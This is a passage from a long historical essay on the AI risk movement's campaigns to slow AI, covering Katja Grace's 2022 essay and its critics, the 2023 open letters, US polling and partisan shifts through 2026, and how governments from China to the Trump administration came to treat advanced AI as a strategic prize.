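Some in the AI risk community had changed course before Yudkowsky. Two months earlier, in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) asked why people who feared AI so rarely tried to slow it down. Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, a small group that surveys AI researchers and studies how technologies develop. She published the essay on 22 December 2022, about three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Within half a year, two open letters had put AI risk on front pages, and people could see whether a public campaign would discredit the subject or turn it into a partisan dispute.

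### The reasons for not trying

Grace found that when she raised the idea of slowing down AI, people around her usually answered "of course not" and then avoided the subject. She agreed with another writer that the subject had been close to taboo.

Many of the reasons she collected were about feasibility. People told her that it was hard enough to convince AI professors, let alone most of humanity, and that even a huge effort might gain only a few years. Others were about harm. Scott Alexander had raised a version of the displacement fear, that a slowdown would mainly hold back the United States and the most careful companies. He also worried that campaigning would betray the safety community's friends at AI companies, whose goodwill helped keep safety on the agenda. Some people feared ignorant regulators. Others thought fast progress was safer, because a steady advance would make it harder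 for one project to leap ahead.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Grace quotes, made both kinds of argument. He thought an attempt to slow AGI research through regulation would fail because everybody likes cures and jobs. More than 20 years after Yudkowsky made his version of the backfire argument, Byrnes also thought the attempt would be "massively counterproductive", because AI researchers would come to see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

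Grace suspected that some people also had motives they were less willing to defend. They hoped AI would arrive in time to save them from dying of old age, or they disliked being on the side of the Luddites. Some heard "slow down AI" and thought of sabotage or terrorism, an association that had been a problem since Bill Joy's essay.

### Grace's answers and her critics

Grace answered people who thought nobody could hold back a valuable technology by listing technologies that had been held back for safety or ethical reasons. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year. Hardly anybody tries to clone humans, even though countries made no explicit agreement against it. None of her examples had as much money behind it as AI soon would, and the vaccine case shows that caution can also lead to deaths.

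She answered the worry about races with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and one who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other, so in an ordinary arms race building is always the better choice. But if any building brings a 50 per cent chance of a disaster in which each player loses 10 units, each does best by copying the other. A player who builds alone then loses 1 unit on average, while the other loses 10. If both build, each loses 6 on average, and if neither builds, nobody loses anything. With the same payoffs, building is always the better choice if the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent and always the worse choice if it is above 90 per cent.

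Grace made up these payoffs and told readers not to rely on them, but they show how a warning could slow a race. If a campaign raised both players' estimates of the danger from 10 per cent to 60 per cent, each would be willing to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same.

She also argued against the fear of unworkable rules. Writing a law that makes AI safe may take deep understanding, she said, but rules written without it slow things down every day, usually by accident. This reassures only people who think delay is useful, and Yudkowsky did not think so in 2001.

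Grace responded to the worry about alienating AI researchers by pointing out that many of them shared the concern. In surveys, the median machine-learning researcher gave AI a 5 to 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity. She thought that if laboratories reacted badly to a campaign, people should call that a risk of punishment, not a betrayal by the campaigners. She also thought that people outside the safety community could do the campaigning. She doubted that the public was hard to convince, since a makeup artist at a Sephora shop had once given her a long rant about the dangers of advanced AI. But a reader of the essay reported that friends and family thought the idea was crazy.

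Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, gave two main reasons for disagreeing with her. First, a slowdown could create an "overhang", in which chips and algorithms keep improving while nobody builds the largest systems. When building resumed, AI might improve very suddenly, which would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. Second, he expected restrictions to constrain careful developers most. An alarmed public might demand limits on AGI companies, and these might cover the companies with safety teams but miss those that scoff at AGI and say they are only building powerful tools. Development could then shift to less careful companies within the same country. A computing threshold like the one in the European Union's AI Act largely avoids this problem, because it applies whatever a company calls its product.

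Another critic of pauses argued that alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and that much of the theory they produced now seems irrelevant. If that is typical, extra time is worth less than Grace assumed. Someone else complained that she had grouped very different things together, from cutting investment in chips to agreeing on good practice, and that several were already happening.

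Grace tentatively guessed that some efforts to slow AI were a good idea, but her main point was that people should think about it. A reviewer later ranked her essay among the most important LessWrong posts of 2022, and had noticed many people adopting a slowdown as a goal around that time. The reviewer was uneasy about the arguments winning support, such as those about jobs, copyright and disinformation, because they would also count against many technologies that do not threaten anyone's survival.

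### Two letters in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, whose 2015 letter had been gently worded, published a letter calling on all laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Russell, Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

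No leading laboratory paused after the letter. Pranksters added false signatures to the early list, and Musk had registered an AI company that same month, so his motives were easy to question. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical nuance. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, well-known critics of large language models, accused its backers of spreading fear and hype about future machines while ignoring the harm that AI companies were already doing. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. At a White House briefing, a reporter brought up his prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the room laughed.

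On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who ran OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It included no demand for a pause or a law, so chief executives could sign it without promising anything, as they could with the 2015 letter. But it used the word "extinction", which the organizers of the 2015 letter had avoided.

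### What Americans tell pollsters

Ordinary people in the United States are willing to say that they worry about AI, which would be surprising if the campaigns had made AI risk look ridiculous. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago. Between 24 and 28 September 2026, 64 per cent said that AI in the United States was developing too quickly, about a quarter were content with the pace, and 8 per cent found it too slow. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports similar answers from that February, when 63 per cent chose "too quickly" and 2 per cent "too slowly".

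Pollsters can get larger majorities by asking more leading questions. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reports that 77 per cent of adults in a May 2025 poll wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". That wording is leading because few people would oppose getting it right. A Fox News poll did give voters a reason to prefer speed. It asked them to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and 8 in 10 still chose careful development.

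Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys conducted in 2026 to see how much the wording of the question matters, and found more people negative than positive about AI in all five. Roser used only surveys with random samples, because polls that anyone can join sometimes give absurd results. In June, 52 per cent of the 3,488 adults in Pew's survey were "more concerned than excited" about AI and 9 per cent were "more excited than concerned", while 37 per cent chose the middle answer that Pew offered. In March, 55 per cent of the 1,397 adults whom Quinnipiac University telephoned expected AI to do more harm than good, and 34 per cent expected more good. In October, Ipsos asked 2,545 adults about AI's effect on society, and 17 per cent called it "extremely bad" while 2 per cent called it "extremely good".

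Only one of the questions Roser discusses is about human extinction, the danger that most worried the early AI risk community. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. The words "could potentially" make it easy to agree, and respondents didn't have to rank extinction against other concerns, such as food prices. Still, few people would say they were concerned if they thought only cranks took the idea seriously.

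### ChatGPT or the campaigners

Pew Research Center has asked Americans nearly the same question since 2021, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the results through 2026.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
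| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the increase in concern came between the surveys of December 2022 and summer 2023. ChatGPT had been out for two weeks at the time of the first survey. By the second, tens of millions of people had tried it, OpenAI had released GPT-4, and both letters had appeared. The dates alone do not show how much of the increase was due to the products and how much to the warnings.

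Other evidence suggests that the products mattered more. The March letter was a reaction to GPT-4. Hinton, probably the most influential new voice of 2023, said that the abilities of recent chatbots had changed his mind about how soon AI might outthink people. Campaigners kept warning the public for three more years, with more money and more famous supporters, but the share of concerned Americans stayed between 50 and 52 per cent. If their warnings had caused most of the jump in 2023, the later ones should probably have raised concern further.

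Many people also worry about things that the extinction campaigners seldom discuss. Pew Research Center links the growing concern among young adults to jobs. In 2026, for the first time, more than half of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI. Wilkins (2026), in *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out*, reports that negative feeling about AI has grown as people have become more familiar with it, and that some of this feeling is about data centres. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that he pictures driverless lorries running up and down the motorway all night, a worry that does not depend on having heard of Yudkowsky.

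The campaigners probably had more influence on how people think about losing control of AI. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But by then the heads of AI companies were also warning about loss of control, so even on this issue the campaigners weren't solely responsible for public opinion.

### Standing with officials and researchers

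None of these polls asked whether people trusted the campaigners. A person can think that AI is moving too fast and still regard PauseAI as a group of eccentrics. It is also easy to tell a pollster that AI should slow down, while an official who agrees has to take on companies, donors and colleagues who worry about China. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent of adults disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI, but he still resisted a slowdown because of competition with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders.

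Officials' behaviour is better evidence of what they find credible. Seven months after the laughter at the White House, the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that mentioned the potential for catastrophic harm. The extinction statement can't have caused all of this, but ministers would have found it hard to dismiss the danger when the heads of the leading laboratories had just signed a warning about it. After that, the campaigners' standing depended heavily on who was in office. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of seeking to capture its regulators through "fear-mongering".

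The clearest evidence on researchers' views is a survey that Grace and colleagues ran in October 2023, after both letters, with 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median answers were 5 or 10 per cent, as in 2022. Researchers who care about the subject may have been more likely to reply, but that was true in both years. The campaigns therefore do not seem to have persuaded the typical researcher or embarrassed researchers out of their concern.

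Byrnes's prediction was half right. Campaigners did make powerful enemies, but many of them were investors, and AI researchers were about as divided as before. He did not foresee that in the autumn of 2026 leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI would call for a slowdown themselves.

### An experiment on distraction

Gebru and her colleagues had objected that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does, such as discrimination. This is also a backfire argument, though the early AI risk community didn't worry about it much. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

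In three preregistered online experiments, researchers randomly assigned a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present effects on society, or its benefits. They then asked how worried people were about various dangers. People who read about catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Whatever they had read, people were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction.

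This is good evidence that most people can hold both worries at once. But Hoes and Gilardi measured how people felt shortly after reading a few headlines. Their experiments can't show whether warnings about extinction crowd out a bill on discrimination in a legislature, where attention is scarcer because a committee can hold only so many hearings. They also weren't designed to test whether people trust a warning less when it comes from the other party.

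### Which party is afraid

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited was about 15 points higher among Republicans, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). The parties were level in 2025, and by June 2026 Democrats were more concerned by 7 points. Polls by YouGov (2026) and others that year differ on the size of the gap.

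| Date | Pollster and source | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Pew, in Tech Brew | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% |
| 29 May–1 June 2026 | YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | Pew, in Roser | More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% |
| 18–21 September 2026 | YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
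| 24–28 September 2026 | AP-NORC, in Labow | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |

The September gaps are large, but the table does not prove that the parties moved apart over the summer, because the questions and the pollsters differ. The Pew surveys are safer to compare with one another, and they show a slow reversal.

The reversal fits the change of president better than anything campaigners did. Republicans were more worried under Joe Biden, and Democrats became more worried under Trump, who favours rapid development. Trust in the government moved similarly. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had less confidence than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. In a poll reported by The Washington Times (2026), OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans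 than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

AI has become somewhat politicized, but far from completely. More than half of Republicans still think that AI is developing too fast. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control, while the parties disagreed more sharply about the environment and competition with other countries. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue, since 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither.

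In legislatures, members of the same party have often disagreed about AI. In 2024 California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill by a Democratic state senator, Scott Wiener, after Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress opposed it. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure that would have blocked state AI laws for years. That September Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed federal testing for the most advanced AI systems. A month later, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice signed a Future of Life Institute statement against building superintelligence.

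The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026 is more of a warning sign. Its sponsors, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, are both on the left of American politics. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine *Reason* argued in November that it would criminalize AI systems already in use. If that reading is right, the old fear of clumsy rules was reasonable. But Congress has not passed the bill, and Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Republicans who also worry about advanced AI may find it harder to support a halt that voters associate with Sanders.

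### Money against the "doomers"

Opponents of the safety campaigns organized soon after the letters. In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto that listed "existential risk" among ideas hostile to technology. That month *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI advisers in congressional offices, and critics took this as proof of a billionaire's plot. The advisers had been working quietly, much as the research-first strategy recommended, but this did not protect them and probably made the story worse.

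In August 2025 Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a fund with more than $100 million to spend on elections. Its first target was Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI safeguards.

Leading the Future backs friendly candidates in both parties, so it has no interest in making AI safety a purely Democratic cause. Its $100 million budget also suggests that the safety campaigners have not been discredited, since investors rarely spend that much to defeat people whom nobody takes seriously. The label "doomer" is meant to discredit the campaigners, and White House officials have used it, but public concern has not fallen since it caught on.

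It is unclear how much of this opposition the campaigners could have avoided. Companies with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake would have fought costly rules whoever proposed them, including rules about jobs or copyright. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* claims only that badly judged or badly executed efforts at restraint could lead to backlash or polarization without making anyone safer. The California bill may be an example, since it helped to mobilize the industry and did not become law. But in 2025 Newsom signed a milder law by the same senator.

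### A lawsuit against agreeing

One reaction, a lawsuit, matches none of the fears of the 2000s. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. They claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they supply, because customers then get less or pay more. A court would normally want evidence of an actual agreement, and similar public statements by several executives may not be enough.

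The early writers expected companies to ignore a warning or exploit it. They did not plan for executives who accepted the warning and whose customers then sued them for saying so. Lawyers later noticed the problem, and by 2021 Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield had published a long analysis of how competition law might obstruct cooperation on AI safety. Grace's list of ways to slow AI had included organizing laboratories to agree on when to pause a line of research, the kind of arrangement that worries antitrust lawyers.

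Even a weak lawsuit can make executives more careful about meeting. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law requiring every developer to slow down would largely remove the antitrust risk, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making an agreement among themselves.

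## Why governments came to treat AI as a strategic prize

President Trump resisted a slowdown in 2026 because he did not want China to overtake the United States in AI. People who feared strategic attraction had predicted years earlier that warnings about AGI would lead governments to reason this way. If they were right, officials should have heard such warnings before making their big decisions and acted partly because of them. Trade, military rivalry or visible progress in AI is enough to explain most of these decisions. The case that warnings influenced governments is stronger after 2020, when people with ties to the AI risk community began to enter them.

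### AlphaGo and China's plan of 2017

On 20 July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan for AI. The goals were for China to keep pace with the world's best by 2020 and to become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) a year.

The best-known prompt for the plan was the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. It beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. More than 280 million people in China watched the match against Lee Sedol, according to the investor Kai-Fu Lee in an extract published by TVO. Two professors who had advised the government said that AlphaGo's victories had influenced the plan, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Quartz's *China got a wake up call on AI*. *Deciphering China's AI Dream*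 (Ding, 2018) adds that the professors called AlphaGo's success a "Sputnik moment". It helped persuade the Chinese government to invest in AI, whereas Ben Goertzel and his co-author had once hoped that a larger "AGI Sputnik" might lead governments to regulate.

China's State Council gave its reasons in the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), which is available in English from DigiChina. It said that developed countries were already treating AI as a way to become more competitive and secure, and that China had to seize the initiative. It also expected AI to raise productivity, improve care for an ageing population and help the authorities detect threats to social stability. The risks it listed included lost jobs, invasions of privacy and trouble for international relations. The Council wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", but this did not amount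 to a warning that machines might escape control.

Chinese officials had also been planning for AI before they saw AlphaGo at its best. A May 2016 plan, translated by CSET as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, was part of an economic campaign launched in 2015. Ding considers economic benefit the main immediate motive for China's AI policy. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), who translated the 2017 plan, also stress domestic problems in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*. Creemers wrote that the plan was "not a moonshot" and was more like a wish list for Santa. Two of his colleagues thought that a science ministry with waning influence was using AI to stay relevant. The Chinese military was interested in AI too. In June 2017, Kania's *AlphaGo and Beyond* was already describing its plans for "intelligentized" warfare.

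None of this suggests that anyone in Beijing acted because of a warning about AGI. But there is an indirect link, because the Singularity Institute's network had helped DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, find its first large investor. Facebook was also working on a Go program, so some company would probably have beaten the champions within a few years anyway, and the warnings may only have made the shock come sooner.

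The warnings also reached some Chinese readers directly, and not all of them concluded that China should race. Ding describes a 2017 book by the research institute of Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. The book calls for "strong regulations" and discusses in detail the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute had drawn up at a conference that January. Other Chinese AI leaders dismissed calls for regulation.

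### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), officials said that China used such chips for weapons of mass destruction, autonomous military systems and human rights abuses. In arguing for the restrictions, one official also cited China's goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, which Chinese officials had adopted partly after seeing a Western program win at Go.

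Three weeks earlier, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had announced a change of policy. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he argued that it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Officials cited this phrase when they briefed the public on the controls, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022). Sullivan talked about economic growth and military modernization, but did not mention any risk of AI itself causing a catastrophe.

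Public alarm about chatbots cannot have been the reason, because OpenAI released ChatGPT almost two months later. But some officials already expected AI to become extremely powerful. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, says he became convinced between 2018 and 2020. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he singles out a 2020 paper on "scaling laws" by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic. Its equations described how AI models improve with more computing power, and GPT-3, released a few months later, seemed to confirm them. Buchanan concluded that whoever controlled the chips would have a great advantage.

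Chris McGuire, who also worked on the controls, gives a similar account in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* (2026). Some of his colleagues were certain the scaling laws would hold, while he thought this was only a strong possibility. They expected better AI to help with military logistics, battlefield decisions and cyberattacks, and to bring large economic benefits. McGuire thought the controls would be worthwhile even if progress slowed.

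Buchanan likewise says the policy did not depend on "AGI assumptions", because the same chips are useful for nuclear weapons research and codebreaking. But in March 2025 he told the journalist Ezra Klein, in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, that the administration had been preparing for something it expected to arrive after it left office. Evidently he and his colleagues had larger expectations than those in the press release, so officials' public reasons are incomplete evidence of why they acted.

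The AI risk community also played a part. Buchanan and several others who worked on the controls had been at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University that began in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had worked at FHI and later joined the Biden White House. They entered government much as the research-first strategy recommended, through careful research and quiet conversations among experts, and this helped convince officials in Washington that computing power was worth competing for.

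Saying that the community caused the controls would overstate its role. Most of these people had careers in national security and would have worried about China anyway. McGuire points out that the first Trump administration had used the same legal device in 2020 to cut off the Chinese company Huawei from foreign chipmakers. Without CSET, the controls might have come later or focused less on AI, but American officials were already moving toward them.

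### Bletchley Park and the testing institutes

Alarm had a clearer effect on the British government, which did not respond by trying to build AGI. On 24 May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Six days later all three signed the statement on extinction, and about a week after that Sunak announced the summit held at Bletchley Park in November. In a speech shortly before the summit, he explained why he was holding it and repeated the experts' comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, though he told people not to lose sleep over the risk. He also had a national motive, which was to make Britain the home of AI safety regulation.

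China sent a delegation and signed the summit's declaration. Tomasik's friend had feared that governments would start racing once they took AI seriously. At the summit, two rivals heard about the danger together and agreed on a declaration, although it committed them to very little.

The more lasting result was a new kind of public body. Sunak set up an AI Safety Institute to test the most advanced models, and the United States announced its own during the summit. President Biden had just ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised to set limits on the risks they would accept, and not to develop or release a model they could not keep within those limits. Several governments also signed a statement there on cooperation between their institutes. LawAI describes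 the statement as giving the institutes the fairly narrow role of supporting research, testing and guidance. Germany has since decided to create an institute, mainly, it seems, to learn how advanced models affect its cybersecurity.

The warnings also reached the United Nations. In June 2023 its secretary-general, António Guterres, called the alarm bells about AI "deafening" and said the loudest came from the people who had designed it. He said he favoured an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, as Bill Hibbard had in 2003. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI without inspection powers.

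These bodies turned out to depend on who was in office. At a third summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Britain and the United States both dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names that year, but they kept the institutes, which went on testing models.

### *Situational Awareness* and the "Manhattan Project"

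The strongest evidence that people who feared AI contributed to the race is *Situational Awareness*, a long essay Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He knew the warnings about AI firsthand, having worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people and, before that, at a foundation that funded effective altruist causes.

Aschenbrenner extended the trends in computing power and algorithms and concluded that AGI was plausible by 2027. He thought companies could then run huge numbers of AI researchers and make a decade of progress in a year or less, which would produce superintelligence. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage. In his view, American laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal them. He therefore expected the US government to take over AGI development by about 2028, and thought it should. He took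 the danger of losing control of AI seriously and saw it as another reason to stay well ahead, because a country with a comfortable lead could give up some of it to work on safety.

People had feared that audiences would hear that AI was powerful and miss the warning that it was dangerous, but Aschenbrenner believed both and still recommended a race. Christine Peterson had made much the same argument to Congress about nanotechnology in 2003, when hardly anyone there thought the machines were possible, whereas by 2024 legislators had used ChatGPT.

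His essay spread quickly among investors and in Washington, and that September Ivanka Trump recommended it online. On 19 November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its annual report, which recommended above all that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commissioners wanted the government to give AI and data-centre companies multiyear contracts and their supplies the highest defence priority. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power. The journalist Garrison Lovely replied that the report contained no real evidence that China was racing to AGI.

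The timing makes Aschenbrenner's influence plausible, and so does the term AGI, which government reports had seldom used. The commissioners also presented AGI as a prize and left out most of the danger, as one would expect if they had accepted only half of his warning. But Congress had created the commission in 2000 to watch China, and it would probably have asked for more spending on AI whatever he wrote. The Manhattan Project is also an obvious comparison, which Altman had used in 2015 when he proposed what became OpenAI.

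Members of the effective altruism movement argued on their forum about who was to blame. One critic wrote that the AI safety movement had always tried to convince people that AGI was imminent and immensely powerful, so nobody should be surprised when some of them ignored the danger and decided to build it first. Someone replied that AGI would probably be powerful, and asked whether people should lie about it. They added that much of the movement had argued against discussing AI's abilities in public, and thought this silence had achieved little because the power of AI becomes obvious once it starts to arrive. Another member objected to blaming a whole community for what one person wrote, and compared it to blaming every physicist of the 1930s for the atomic bomb.

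The critic was right that the reaction was predictable, since people in the same circle had predicted it a decade earlier. But the commissioners would have noticed AI even if every safety advocate had said nothing. By November 2024, hundreds of millions of people had used a chatbot, and companies were spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres. Aschenbrenner probably made the commissioners think about AGI in particular, and about a race with a single finishing line.

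Others attacked his conclusion, arguing that most wars are limited and that better technology doesn't guarantee victory in them, as the United States found in Afghanistan. They also argued that calling every advance in AI a threat to national security could become a self-fulfilling prophecy by driving China to speed up.

The recommendation was not binding. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme he compared to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose was to use AI for scientific research at national laboratories, not to build AGI.

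### Winning the race without fearing AGI

Trump revoked Biden's order on safety tests within hours of starting his second term in January 2025. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, writes that Trump considered the order a threat to innovation and to the US lead over China. The day Trump revoked the order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came surprisingly close to the best American ones, and Trump described it as a wake-up call for American industry.

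In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The plan said that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It called for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and more exports of American AI.

Of these cases, the plan is the hardest to blame on the warnings. David Sacks, one of the three officials who introduced it, regarded "doomers" as opponents, and a few weeks later he wrote that their predictions of a rapid leap to superintelligence had been wrong. He wanted to win a race for markets and military strength, a goal that did not depend on believing AGI was near. The fears did have a small influence on the plan, which also called for research into how AI systems work and for the government to test advanced models for national security risks.

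### Early access, export letters and an accord

In 2026 the same administration began deciding who could use the best American models. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes how the administration promised to leave the industry alone, then intervened in particular companies without clear rules.

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026), the order told the security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' skill at cyber operations, and to let developers volunteer unreleased models for early access. A commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* said that Trump had rejected a similar draft as too regulatory, and that the main change was a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. The commentator considered the order a mistake, but also a fairly major win for officials who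 cared about safety. The Brennan Center (2026) attributes the order to concern about the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models. Officials were therefore responding to what existing AI could do, which they could worry about without a theory of superintelligence.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, as Lawfare recounted that October. McGuire said on ChinaTalk that the department had sent Anthropic a private letter restricting access to the models from abroad and by foreigners in the United States. Harvard Law Review doubts that the export rules cover a model's future answers, since nobody can release something that doesn't exist yet.

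People disagree about why officials did this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes it to security fears. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* expresses the more cynical view that officials were not seriously frightened by the model and were punishing Anthropic. They had been feuding with the company for almost a year over the limits it wanted on military uses of Claude.

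The letter's wording suggests that, besides making the model safe, officials wanted to keep it from other countries as a national asset. The restrictions applied to foreigners, even though an American criminal could misuse a dangerous model just as easily. Officials may have targeted foreigners partly because they thought foreign spies were the most likely attackers.

Later that month, under government pressure, OpenAI initially released its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations that officials had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American companies and help Chinese competitors. This is the old displacement fear, but here security officials imposed the limits without a campaign forcing them to.

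By August the administration had reportedly finished its framework for early access but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only, and Lawfare also concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that Trump was governing AI as he governed other things, through broad personal discretion, rather than turning towards regulating risk. If so, not every restriction of 2026 counts as a success for people who had warned about AI.

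The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, looks more like a response to worry about safety. "Super Intelligence" was Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The companies made voluntary promises of internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta talked at the White House about the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that officials were considering whether to make the terms binding. Public concern was presumably part of the reason for the accord, since the companies would otherwise have had less need to reassure people.

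The accord did not slow anybody down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January. Reviews by the companies' boards are also due in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord will be better judged by whether the auditors can stop a release than by its signing ceremony.

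### Is there an AGI race?

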